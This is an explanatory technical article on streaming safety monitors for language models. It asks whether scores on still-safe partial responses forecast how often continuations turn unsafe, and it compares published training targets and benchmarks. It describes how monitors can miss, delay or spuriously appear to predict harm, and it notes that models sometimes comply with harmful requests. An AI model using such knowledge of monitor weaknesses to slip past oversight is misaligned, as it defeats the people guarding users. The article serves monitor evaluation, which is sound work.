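# Does a safety score on a still-safe partial response predict how often its continuations turn unsafe, and how to test it

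## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Some companies and research groups use safety monitors that score the unfinished response after every token, and a high score can stop the response before the user reads the rest. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim, in different forms, that a score taken while the text is still harmless predicts how often the model would go on to write something harmful.

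A *prefix* is the part of a response written so far, considered together with its prompt. A *safe prefix* contains nothing harmful under the policy the monitor enforces. A *rollout* is one continuation that the model generates from a prefix to the end of the response. Rollouts from the same prefix usually differ because the model samples at random.

To produce next-token probabilities, the model computes a long list of numbers for every token in each of its layers. These lists are its *hidden states*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a logistic regression or small neural network trained on hidden states from a layer near the middle of a deployed model. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the hidden states anyway. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for dialogue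 that turns harmful without overtly toxic wording. Its scoring heads have 387 trainable parameters and add 2.34% to response time, compared with 79.40% for a separate guard model with four billion parameters.

A *streaming guardrail* is any monitor that scores a response during generation and can cut it off, using either hidden states or the text. *FreoStream* (2026) defines one as a function that takes the user's prompt, the response so far and the newest token, and returns a label (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The label is based on a number called the *safety score*. Despite the name, a higher score means a more dangerous prefix. A *judge* is the model or person that labels a completed response safe or unsafe.

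### Why one safe prefix has both safe and unsafe endings

A safety-trained model can refuse a harmful request on one run and comply with it on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how often the software draws less probable tokens). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). Some of that spread comes from mixing temperatures, but even at a fixed temperature of 1.0, changing the seed changed the verdict for 12.6 to 23.6% of prompts. One request for harmful instructions received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones.

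Larsen's responses all start from the bare prompt, but the same thing happens when sampling starts part-way through a response. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), on a probe-based guardrail built by Ant Group's Sing Team AI Security Lab, includes 16 safe prefixes that each led to unsafe responses in three to five of eight rollouts.

Work on reasoning gives some idea of how continuations of the same partial response come to differ. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) had two eight-billion-parameter models answer 100 multiple-choice exam questions, then sampled hundreds of new continuations from each of a series of points in every answer. The mix of final answers stayed nearly flat over long stretches and shifted sharply at a few places, sometimes after a single token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a forking token if replacing it with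 another leads to a very different outcome. In a borderline response, the fork might be the choice between "However" and "First". This is a guess by analogy with exam questions, and refusals may fork more often or more gradually.

### The conditional unsafe rate

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of the response. The *conditional unsafe rate* of the prefix is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim p(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[\,J(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y})\,\right].$$

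Here $p$ is the model's own distribution over continuations of the response, $\tilde{y}$ is one such continuation, the double bar joins it to the text already written, and $J$ is the judge's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Because $J$ is always 0 or 1, the expectation is the probability that a rollout from this prefix ends in a response judged unsafe.

The formula follows *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), which uses a quantity of this form as the training target for StreamGuard, a text-based guardrail. The paper's version is looser because the judge may return any value between 0 and 1, and the continuations may come from a mixture of models (four Llama and Qwen models in the main set-up). A test of a monitor attached to one model has to sample continuations from that model, since another might refuse where this one complies.

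The rate also depends on the judge and safety policy used, so changing the judge can change $V$ even when the model stays the same. Larsen had two judge models label the same responses, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a third label, "Controversial", for text that one reasonable policy would allow and another would forbid.

One property of $V$ follows directly from the definition. The rate before a token is the average of the rates after it, weighted by the probability of each possible token $w$:

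$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x, y_{\le t})\; V(x, y_{\le t}\,w).$$

Suppose the next token after a prefix has a 60% chance of making a safe ending certain and a 40% chance of making an unsafe ending certain. The prefix's rate of unsafe continuations is 0.4, which is also the best possible score, because no monitor could determine at that point how the response will end. If a test compares this score with a single finished response, the score will appear partly wrong whether that response is safe or unsafe. This is the main reason for sampling many rollouts.

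Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for a real model, because the number of possible continuations is astronomically large. The natural estimate is the share of sampled rollouts that the judge labels unsafe:

$$\hat{V}(x, y_{\le t}) = \frac{\text{unsafe rollouts}}{\text{all rollouts}}.$$

The sampling error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, as Bigelow and colleagues confirmed on their own data. If the true rate is 0.12, eight rollouts will all be safe about 36% of the time. With so few rollouts, the estimate for any single prefix is unreliable, so a test has to use many prefixes.

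### Detection and forecasting

A film website's chatbot must not give away endings. A user asks what an old thriller is about, and so far the chatbot has written, "A detective goes back to her home town to look for her brother, and in the last scene she". This text doesn't break the policy. Some continuations will say she "faces a choice that I won't spoil", and others will name the murderer.

*Detection* means judging whether the prefix already breaks the policy, and for a still-safe prefix the right answer is no. *Forecasting* means estimating the probability that its continuation will break the policy. If 60 of 100 rollouts name the murderer, the right forecast is about 0.6. Once the text names the murderer, both tasks have the same answer, so results from text that is already unsafe cannot show which task a monitor is doing.

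A probe can be good at detecting an error in a text without being good at predicting what the error will lead to. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted errors in problems with numerical answers and trained probes on the hidden states of two Llama models. It measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. The probes reached 0.985 and 0.993 at detecting the planted error, but only 0.49 and 0.53 at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong.

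However, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports that probes trained only on complete chains of reasoning could partly predict the safety of the later answer from partial chains. So whether a detector also forecasts has to be measured case by case.

Much of the published evidence concerns a related question. *AERIC* trains one of its heads to recognise prefixes that lie within a fixed number of tokens of the *onset*, the point at which a response first becomes unsafe. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts from the hidden state after the first generated token whether the finished response will count as harmful. Both use the outcome of one response per case, whereas the conditional unsafe rate concerns all the responses that could have followed. Kavumba and colleagues do train on rollouts, but they report their main results as classification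 accuracy on labelled responses and the timeliness of the alarm. These results are useful for evaluating a guardrail, but they do not show that its score tracks $V$ on safe prefixes.

### Four claims and what would refute them

The most direct published result is the one in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, where the share of unsafe rollouts rose from about 0.02 among the lowest-scoring safe prefixes to 0.43 among the highest-scoring. How much follows from a rise like that depends on which of these claims one has in mind:

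- Claim 1 (ranking): across safe prefixes, the score rises with the conditional unsafe rate.
- Claim 2 (within one prompt): the score still rises with the rate among prefixes of the same prompt.
- Claim 3 (beyond the text): the score gives a better forecast than a good reader of the visible text could.
- Claim 4 (probability): the value of the score can be read as the probability of an unsafe ending.

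Each needs more evidence than the one before but doesn't strictly imply it. For instance, a score could beat a text reader and still be useless for comparing partial responses to the same prompt.

The ranking claim is the easiest to refute. If continuations of high-scoring prefixes turn unsafe no more often than continuations of low-scoring ones, in a sample large enough to rule out chance, the claim is false. It is also easy to confirm for uninteresting reasons, most obviously because the model behaves worse on some prompts than on others.

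The claim is therefore about differences between partial responses to the same prompt. A monitor that detected only the topic of the request would give nearly the same score to every partial response to it, yet could still rank partial responses well across a mixed set of prompts. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) shows the extreme case, in which a predictor that sees only the prompt has to assign the same probability to all four answers sampled from it.

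*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows how misleadingly good the result can look. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a dataset in which the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) was enough to distinguish true answers from false ones. That probe held up when the experimenters removed the giveaway, but another detector, nearly perfect on several other checks, fell to 0.171 on one model. To refute the within-prompt claim, one would take several prefixes for each prompt that differ in how often their continuations turn unsafe, and find that the score does not follow the difference. In the film example, these could be the opening above and one that has digressed into the photography.

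A model computes its hidden state from the text, so a reader with the model's weights and unlimited time could reproduce it. Testing the claim about going beyond the text therefore requires defining "a good reader", and the fairest choice is a text classifier trained on the same prefixes with the same labels. Wang and colleagues gave the competing text-based methods ten generated tokens and their own method only one, but they did not retrain most of the competitors for forecasting. Outperforming methods not trained for forecasting is weak evidence for this claim.

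Two comparisons with trained competitors, both outside safety, suggest that the advantage may be small. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that probes for whether a file was locked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.77 for a simple word-count classifier, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.4 to 3.7 points. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of faulty shortcuts in physics problems, adding hidden states to the other predictors raised AUROC by 0.067, with an interval of −0.001 to 0.137. The lock result is close to what a refutation would look like, because its interval allows only a modest advantage. The physics result is inconclusive, because its interval also includes gains that would be well worth having.

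For the probability claim to hold, scores must match the observed frequencies, however well they rank prefixes. Among prefixes that score 0.3, about 30% of rollouts should end unsafe. If 10% or 60% do, the score is not a probability of that event. Many monitors pass their raw output through a function that maps it to the range from 0 to 1, but this doesn't make it a probability. To be useful, the score must also rank prefixes by risk. About 12% of all rollouts in the SingProbe test were unsafe, so a monitor that gave every prefix a score of 0.12 would have been right on average but unable to distinguish riskier prefixes from safer ones.

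### The steps of the test

A test of all four claims would go as follows:

1. Establish what the score was trained to estimate, since training on rollouts and training on the labels of finished responses give different reasons to expect a forecast.
2. Collect prefixes from many prompts, several for each prompt, and check that every one is still safe under the stated policy.
3. Record the score at the last token of each prefix, before sampling anything further.
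4. Sample rollouts from each prefix with the model that the monitor is meant to watch, and have a judge that is independent of the monitor label the completed responses.
5. Compare the scores with the estimated rates across all prefixes, first for ranking and then for agreement in value.
6. Repeat the comparison among prefixes of the same prompt.
7. Train a text classifier on the same prefixes and labels, and measure how much better the forecast becomes when the score is added to it.

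## What a safety score is trained to estimate

A monitor learns from examples that pair a prefix with a number, the *target*. Training adjusts the monitor to bring its scores as close to the targets as possible. Research groups set the target for a still-safe prefix in different ways. Some use the verdict on the finished response, some use zero because nothing harmful has appeared yet, and some use the share of sampled continuations that turned out harmful. A monitor that perfectly matched the zero targets would give every safe prefix the same score, so its scores could not predict which safe prefixes are more likely to turn unsafe.

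Most of these monitors measure closeness by *binary cross-entropy*. For a label $y$ and a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\ell(y, s) = -y \ln s - (1-y)\ln(1-s).$$

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive.

### The final label at every token

Most safety datasets contain finished responses with one verdict each. The cheapest way to get a target for every prefix is to copy that verdict to every token. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for a classifier that watches the output of Anthropic's Claude models. They fine-tuned a language model with one extra layer that turns its hidden state at each token into a score, and minimised

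$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, s_t),$$

where $y$ is the verdict on the full response and $s_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues added to stabilise training.

This looks like a mistake. Whenever a response goes on to name the murderer, its harmless opening gets the label 1 as well. Kavumba and colleagues object that copying the verdict marks neutral openings such as "The" as unsafe. But "The" also opens many responses that end safely, and there its label is 0. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the training responses with a given prefix end unsafe. If the monitor gives this prefix the score $s$, its average loss there is

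$$-\pi \ln s - (1-\pi)\ln(1-s).$$

The derivative, $-\pi/s + (1-\pi)/(1-s)$, is zero at $s = \pi$, where the loss is lowest. The best possible score for a prefix is therefore a forecast: the share of training responses starting with that prefix that end unsafe. For example, the prefix "The" gets only the average unsafe rate of all the responses that open with it.

A prefix of more than a dozen or so tokens rarely occurs twice in a dataset, so its $\pi$ is usually 0 or 1. A large enough monitor could memorise these values. A smaller one has to give similar scores to similar hidden states, so its score becomes an average over prefixes with similar hidden states. That average is a useful forecast only if the similarity is related to how the responses end.

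A more serious problem is that $\pi$ depends on which continuations the builders collected for training and in what proportion, whereas the conditional unsafe rate $V$ depends on what the monitored model would write. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write both harmful and harmless answers to each synthetic query, then filtered out refusals. If half of the answers to a query are harmful by design, $\pi$ starts near 0.5 for that query, even if the Claude model that the classifier monitors would refuse it 99 times out of 100. Their output classifier also reads the response without the prompt, so it gives the same opening the same score whether the user asked about cakes or explosives.

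Copied labels would be a sound target for forecasting if the monitored model had written the training responses itself, sampled at its usual settings. The text after any prefix of a response would then be one rollout from that prefix, and the response's verdict would be an unbiased estimate of $V$, with noise that averages out over enough responses. Whether such a monitor can be expected to forecast therefore depends more on the source of its training responses than on the loss.

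### Weights that favour some tokens

Anthropic's next system no longer treated all tokens equally. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, again with one label for each whole exchange. They consider two exchanges that share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Plain cross-entropy pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the opening, and they treat this as an error because the opening is harmless.

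As a forecast, 0.5 is exactly right, since one of the two continuations was harmful. The new loss is meant to remove this forecast. There is a good practical reason for doing so: a single high score blocks the rest of a response, and a probe that gave 0.5 to every ambiguous opening would either block many harmless answers or need a very high threshold. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

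Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw output, a log-odds, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The function $\sigma$ converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and $-3$ becomes about 0.05. The constant $\tau$, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring tokens.

In a harmful exchange, the highest scores should fall on the harmful text, so that text gets nearly all the weight and the opening gets little. The opening gets more weight in a harmless exchange, where no passage scores much higher than the rest. The probe therefore learns about openings that occur in both kinds of exchange mainly from the harmless ones.

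To see what this does to a forecast, let a prefix have weight $w_1$ in responses that end unsafe and $w_0$ in responses that end safe. The average loss is now $-\pi w_1 \ln s - (1-\pi) w_0 \ln(1-s)$, and the same calculation as before gives the best score:

$$s^* = \frac{\pi w_1}{\pi w_1 + (1-\pi) w_0}.$$

Suppose unsafe answers are 500 tokens long and refusals are 100, and each response's tokens have equal weights that add up to 1. Then $w_1 = 0.002$ and $w_0 = 0.01$, so a prefix with $\pi = 0.4$ should score 0.12, and one with $\pi = 0.8$ should score 0.44.

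The effect is easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

When the ratio of weights is constant, the loss divides the odds of every prefix by the same number, here five. Riskier prefixes still score higher, but the scores are no longer calibrated, since a score of 0.44 now corresponds to a rate of 0.8. Anyone who knows the ratio can correct the scores by multiplying their odds by five.

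The real ratio varies because the weights depend on the probe's own predictions. Suppose each exchange has 200 scored tokens, and the first 100 are a harmless opening with a raw output of $-3$. If the second half is also harmless and scores $-3$, every token has a weight of 0.005. If the second half is blatantly harmful and scores $+3$, the weight of each opening token drops to about 0.000025, which is about 200 times smaller. If the harm is subtle and the second half scores only 0, the weight drops to about 0.0005, which is about 10 times smaller than in the harmless case.

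The formula can even rank two openings wrongly, giving the riskier one the lower score. An opening that leads to blatant harm in 80% of cases gets a score of about 0.02, while one that leads to subtle harm in 40% of cases gets about 0.06.

These numbers are invented, and a real probe cannot fit each opening separately. The formula also treats the weights as fixed, but they change throughout training. As an opening's score falls, its weight in harmful exchanges also falls, which makes a further fall easier. Despite these simplifications, it is clear that the more conspicuous the harm that follows an opening, the less that harm counts towards the opening's score.

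A training target designed to suppress forecasts on harmless openings helped to make a better guardrail. Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the loss on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe trained with both the weights and the 16-token averaging let through the fewest attacks, and the probe trained with neither let through the most.

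The *SingProbe Technical Report* uses a gentler version of the same idea. It objects that weights taken directly from the raw outputs are unreliable early in training, when a token can score high by accident and then dominate the loss. Its own weights are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/\theta}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\beta p_{t'}/\theta}}, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\operatorname{std}(p)}{\kappa}\right),$$

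where $p_t$ is the score as a number between 0 and 1, $\operatorname{std}(p)$ measures how much the scores vary, and $\theta$ and $\kappa$ are constants. While all scores are alike, $\beta$ is near 0 and every token in a response counts equally. As the scores spread out, $\beta$ rises towards 1 and high-scoring tokens gain weight.

Because $p_t$ stays between 0 and 1, the weights in one response can differ by a factor of at most $e^{1/\theta}$. For two tokens with scores of 0.05 and 0.95, the Anthropic loss gives the second about 360 times the weight of the first. SingProbe's loss would give it about 2.5 times the weight with $\theta = 1$ and about 8,000 times with $\theta = 0.1$, so how much of the forecast remains depends heavily on $\theta$.

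According to the SingProbe report, a harmless opening has a larger relative weight in safe responses than in unsafe ones, so $w_0 > w_1$. SingProbe's loss also makes the weights sum to 1 within each response, so the length effect from the worked example applies here too. If the ratio of $w_0$ to $w_1$ doesn't vary too much between prompts, SingProbe's score should rank safe prefixes by their $\pi$ but be lower than $\pi$.

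The monitored model may not match $\pi$. SingProbe combined public datasets with synthetic examples, and paired unsafe prompts with both harmful responses and refusals or safe alternatives. The monitored model processed these texts to supply the hidden states, but its own tendency to refuse or comply did not determine the proportions of harmful and safe responses. We would expect the rise in unsafe rollouts that the report found among its safe prefixes if roughly the same openings are risky in the training data and for the model. The loss gives no reason to expect the levels of risk to match as well.

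### Scores that may only rise

A guardrail that stops a response cannot take the decision back, because the user never sees the rest. Some training methods build this into the score. Sharma and colleagues began with the separate score at each token, as above, and gradually replaced it with the highest score so far:

$$s_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{t' \le t} \sigma(z_{t'}).$$

In the reported experiments, the running maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, since each score then passes a learning signal to only one token. The mixing weight $\omega$ therefore rises gradually from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

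A running maximum cannot be a correct forecast at every token, because it never falls. The conditional unsafe rate before a token is the average of the rates after each possible next token, so a correct forecast that rises on some continuations must fall on others. When the film chatbot writes "faces a choice that I won't spoil", the risk drops sharply, but the running maximum stays at its earlier value, which is at best the highest forecast made so far.

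Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, built a similar preference into a probe from Alibaba that carries a small memory from token to token. They rejected the simplest approach, which applies the response's label to the last token only, for two reasons. It encourages late alarms, and it leaves the earlier scores unconstrained, although any one of them can stop the response. In their loss, the first ten tokens of every response have the label "benign" and the last ten have the verdict on the whole response. The tokens in between have no label, and two further terms shape the scores there:

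$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell(0,s_t) + \sum_{t=T-N+1}^{T}\ell(y,s_t)\right) + \lambda_1 \operatorname{mean}\,|z_{t+1}-z_t| + \lambda_2 \operatorname{mean}\,\max(0,\, z_t - z_{t+1}).$$

$N$ is 10. The term with $\lambda_1$ penalises every change in the raw output from one token to the next, and the term with $\lambda_2$ penalises falls. (The paper prints the last difference the other way round, but describes it as a penalty on downward steps.)

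Kelp's training target is zero for the first ten tokens, regardless of the prompt or the rest of the response, so its score there should not forecast whether the response turns unsafe. After that, the score in an unsafe response has to rise from low to high. If it rises without ever falling, each loss term has the same value whether the rise happens at token 15 or token 400. The loss therefore doesn't determine when the score should rise, and the rise will tend to come where the hidden states best separate unsafe responses from safe ones. That could be at the harmful passage itself or at an early sign that the model will comply, and only measurement could show which.

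Kelp trains each probe on responses from the model it is meant to protect, which is an advantage for forecasting. But the model generated those responses by always choosing the most probable token. Each prompt has only one response, and the data contain no examples of the same prefix ending in different ways.

Li and colleagues also describe a step meant to anticipate rising risk. After each token, it moves the probe's memory a little further in the direction it has just moved. The step size in use is 1/2048, so this adds less than 0.05% of the latest change and probably contributes little to any forecast.

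### Labels that mark the onset

The Qwen Team at Alibaba took a more expensive route for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of its guard model. It wanted to find the token at which each unsafe training response becomes unsafe, and it used rollouts to find it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the procedure:

1. Take a response that already has the label "unsafe" or "controversial", and cut it after each token $i$ to get a prefix $P_i$.
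2. Have several language models continue each prefix, giving $k$ rollouts.
3. Have the non-streaming version of Qwen3Guard judge every completed response.
4. Flag token $i$ if at least $X\%$ of the rollouts are unsafe or controversial. The team set $X$ to 85, because in pilot experiments this agreed well with human annotations.
5. Show each flagged prefix to a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with the instruction to judge only the text so far and not to predict what follows.
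6. Take the first token that both checks call unsafe as the boundary. That token and all later ones get the label of the response, and all earlier ones count as safe.

The share in step 4 estimates the conditional unsafe rate for a group of models rather than for a single monitored model. The threshold then discards most of the information in that estimate. For the film prefix, 60% of rollouts name the murderer and the result is "safe", as it would be at 5% or 80%.

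Step 5, a second check on the text alone, removes most of what is left. According to the report, rollouts can overestimate the risk of a token, because language models may go on to write harmful content even when the token itself is harmless. The check is a sensible remedy if the aim is to find where harmful content begins. A forecast, however, should pick out a harmless prefix with 95% unsafe continuations, and here that prefix is labeled 0.

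By the same argument as before, the best score under these labels is the probability that the response has already passed the boundary. On a prefix that is clearly still safe, this is close to zero whatever the continuations would be. In practice the score probably starts to rise a little early, because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and nobody can place the boundary exactly. Human annotators agreed so little on single tokens that the Qwen Team had them mark whole sentences in its test data. The score should therefore appear to forecast unsafe content in the last few tokens before the onset. A strong forecast a hundred tokens earlier would be surprising and would need an explanation other than the training target.

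Boundary labels also influence later monitors. *FreoStream* uses the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model to label the tokens in its training data. Its second component writes a short summary of what is likely to follow, reasons about it and gives a verdict. This component runs only after the first raises an alarm, and the system blocks the response only if both classify it as unsafe, so the prediction can only cancel alarms.

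### The average over rollouts

StreamGuard, the text-based guardrail of Kavumba and colleagues, also starts from rollouts, but it uses their mean verdict, the estimate $\hat V$, directly as the prefix's target. Binary cross-entropy also works with fractional targets, and the best score is then the average target. Errors from the small number of rollouts cancel out over many similar prefixes. This is the only target discussed here whose best score is, by design, the conditional unsafe rate.

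In the main version, four models generate the rollouts: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each generates four continuations per prefix at temperature 0.7, making 16 per prefix. The judge is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in its strict version, which counts controversial text as unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues sampled rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their four training datasets came from such prompts. At the last token of a response, the target is the dataset's own label, since there is nothing left to forecast. In the datasets with long responses, they computed targets densely at the start and more sparsely later.

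StreamGuard learns the rate for the mixture of the four models, which can differ greatly from the rate for any one of them. If their rates for some prefix are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the target is about 0.3, which is right for the third model but badly wrong for the first and the last. Training on the mixture is therefore a source of error in a forecast about one particular model, though it is a strength in a general-purpose guardrail. Because the targets are attached to pieces of text, Kavumba and colleagues could reuse them to train Gemma and Qwen models, which divide text into different tokens. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way missed 3.5% of unsafe responses, compared with 5.5% for the Llama model of the same size.

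They tested the timing of alarms on the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses. Annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence in each response, and an alarm was on time if it came by the end of that sentence. They measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless responses that share much of their wording with harmful ones. The last column of the table is the average F1 score on six sets of labelled responses. F1, here out of 100, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe responses caught.

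| Guardrail and training target | On time (%) | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict (boundary labels) | 89.9 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard 8B, mean over four models | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 81.9 |
| Highest verdict in place of the mean | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 79.0 |
| Lowest verdict in place of the mean | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 80.9 |
| Rollouts from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 80.9 |
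| Rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 80.4 |

Changing only the rollout model, from Llama to Qwen, lowered the share of on-time alarms by eight percentage points. This fits the point about mixtures, since the two models continue the same text differently and guardrails trained on their continuations learn different risks. The density of the targets mattered much less. Across the eight schedules Kavumba and colleagues tried, on-time alarms stayed between 92.4 and 93.5%, and average F1 between 81.1 and 82.0. The densest schedule had a target at each of the first 64 tokens and at every fourth token after that, while the sparsest had one at only about every eighth token from the start.

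### Why better moderation does not test the forecast

StreamGuard's lead of 92.6% to 89.9% amounts to about 22 of the 813 responses and doesn't establish that it has learned to forecast. Its training target may well explain the advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the target's effect because the two systems also differ in their underlying models and training data. The ablations (versions with one ingredient changed) vary how Kavumba and colleagues built the rollout targets, but none of them trains the same Llama model on boundary labels or copied verdicts.

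Even a perfectly controlled comparison would not show whether the scores on safe prefixes follow the rate at which their continuations turn unsafe. All 813 responses are unsafe, so a monitor that always raised an alarm at the first token would be on time in 100% of cases. The false-alarm rate on XSTest guards against this strategy, but it doesn't measure that relationship either. In 91% of cases the marked sentence is the first one, which leaves little opportunity to observe a forecast. An alarm at the end of that sentence still counts as on time, so a good detector can do very well by reacting after the harmful words have appeared.

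The most informative row in the table is the one for the highest verdict, where the target is the worst of the sixteen rollouts. This target is a much poorer estimate of the conditional unsafe rate. If the true rate is 0.12 and the judge gives only 0 or 1, at least one of the sixteen rollouts will be unsafe 87% of the time, so the average target is 0.87. A monitor that learned this target perfectly would be badly miscalibrated. Yet the monitor trained on it has the best timing in the table and the fewest misses. It also has more false alarms and a lower F1, but these result from its greater sensitivity and don't measure how far its scores are from the true rates.

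A monitor could also forecast accurately and still do badly as a guardrail, for example if its threshold were in the wrong place. If 30% of a prefix's continuations turn unsafe and the monitor scores the prefix 0.3, an alarm threshold of 0.5 means the monitor is correct under that rule not to raise an alarm, even when the one response in the test set turns harmful a sentence later. This counts as a late alarm or a miss in the timing test, but the score of 0.3 would be exactly right in a rollout test.

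Kavumba and colleagues already had most of what a direct test needs. They could have set aside some prompts, sampled fresh rollouts from safe prefixes of the responses, and compared StreamGuard's scores with the share of rollouts that turned unsafe. The same comparison works for monitors trained on the other targets, but the expected results differ. A monitor trained with mild weighting should rank prefixes well but score them too low, while one trained on boundary labels should give nearly flat scores until shortly before the unsafe content begins. In every case, the result means little unless the prefixes are still safe, because a few unsafe ones would make a monitor that only detects existing unsafe content appear to predict it.

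## Collecting prefixes that are still safe

Prefixes wrongly labeled "safe" can make a monitor that only detects existing harm appear to predict future harm. Such a monitor gives harmful text high scores and harmless text low scores, and the small differences among its scores for harmless text are unrelated to what comes next. On a set of truly safe prefixes, its scores would show no relationship to the conditional unsafe rate. But if a few prefixes in the set already contain something harmful, the monitor gives them high scores, and all their rollouts count as unsafe because the judge evaluates the whole completed response, including the prefix. This creates a correlation between the scores and the unsafe rate.

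If a share $m$ of the "safe" prefixes in a group is really unsafe, and the rest turn unsafe at rate $r$, the observed rate for the group is

$$m + (1-m)\,r.$$

With $m = 0.10$ and $r = 0.05$, the observed rate is 0.145, almost three times the true one.

A detector makes this worse by concentrating the mislabelled prefixes among the high scores. Suppose 1,000 prefixes are sorted by score into ten groups of 100, 20 of the prefixes are mislabelled, and every other prefix has a rate of 0.05. A good detector puts all 20 in the top group, where $m$ is 0.20 and the observed rate is 0.24. The other nine groups stay at 0.05. Mislabelling only 2% of the prefixes thus makes the top group's observed rate nearly five times that of the others, even though the scores don't predict which safe prefixes will turn unsafe.

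The *SingProbe Technical Report* argues that its own result cannot have this cause, because every prefix was annotated "safe" and the score was recorded before any continuation existed. Recording the score first rules out any influence of the continuation, but ruling out harm inside the prefix depends entirely on the accuracy of the annotations.

### Finding the onset

The same report introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark for whether streaming guardrails stay quiet until the harm begins. To build it, the Sing Team had to find the onset in each unsafe response:

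1. Take prompts and responses from existing safety datasets, and keep a pair only if three language models (Qwen3-235B-A22B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6) all confirm its label.
2. Cut the response into sentences.
3. Form cumulative prefixes: the first sentence, the first two, the first three and so on.
4. Have Kimi-K2.6 label these prefixes in order as safe or unsafe.
5. Stop at the first unsafe one. The onset is the start of the sentence just added, and everything before it is the safe prefix. In a safe response, every prefix has to pass.
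6. Have people verify the result.

People verified only the 210 samples of the core benchmark. A larger version has 2,428 samples. The rollout test in the report used 500 safe prefixes, so a language model alone probably labeled many of them.

Labelling cumulative prefixes is better than labelling sentences one at a time, because whether a sentence breaks the policy can depend on what came before it. For example, "It was the neighbour" reveals nothing by itself, but it breaks the film chatbot's policy if it follows "At last the police learn who killed her brother".

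Of the two errors Kimi can make here, only missing the first harmful sentence matters for a forecasting test. Kimi will probably detect the harm one sentence later, so the recorded "safe" prefix will end with a harmful sentence. That is the worst place for the error, because the test takes the monitor's score at the last token. The other error is calling a harmless prefix unsafe, which makes the recorded onset too early and loses some usable text, but the remaining text is still safe. This probably happens fairly often in long responses, since every sentence is another opportunity for a false alarm. At a 2% false-alarm rate per sentence, 15 harmless sentences give a 26% chance of at least one.

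The Sing Team also noticed that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, which leaves little safe text to test on. It therefore altered the samples to create six tiers:

| Tier | Prompt | Response | What the tier is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Performance on ordinary samples |
| 1 | Harmful | Safe refusal | Catching alarms that react to the request |
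| 2 | Original | Safe prefix with a safe ending | Catching alarms that react to the prefix |
| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then the harmful response | Catching alarms that a harmless preamble delays |
| 4 | Original, with background text in front | Original harmful response | Catching failures due to a cluttered prompt |
| 5 | One harmful question with one to three harmless ones | Harmless answers, then the harmful one | Catching failures when prompt and response both mix safe and harmful parts |

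These tiers test detection, and a good forecaster can do badly on them. In tier 2, the Sing Team took safe prefixes and asked a model to continue them safely. A high score on such a prefix counts as an error, even if most of the monitored model's own continuations would turn harmful. The benchmark's token-level measure has the same bias because it treats a low score as correct for every token before the onset.

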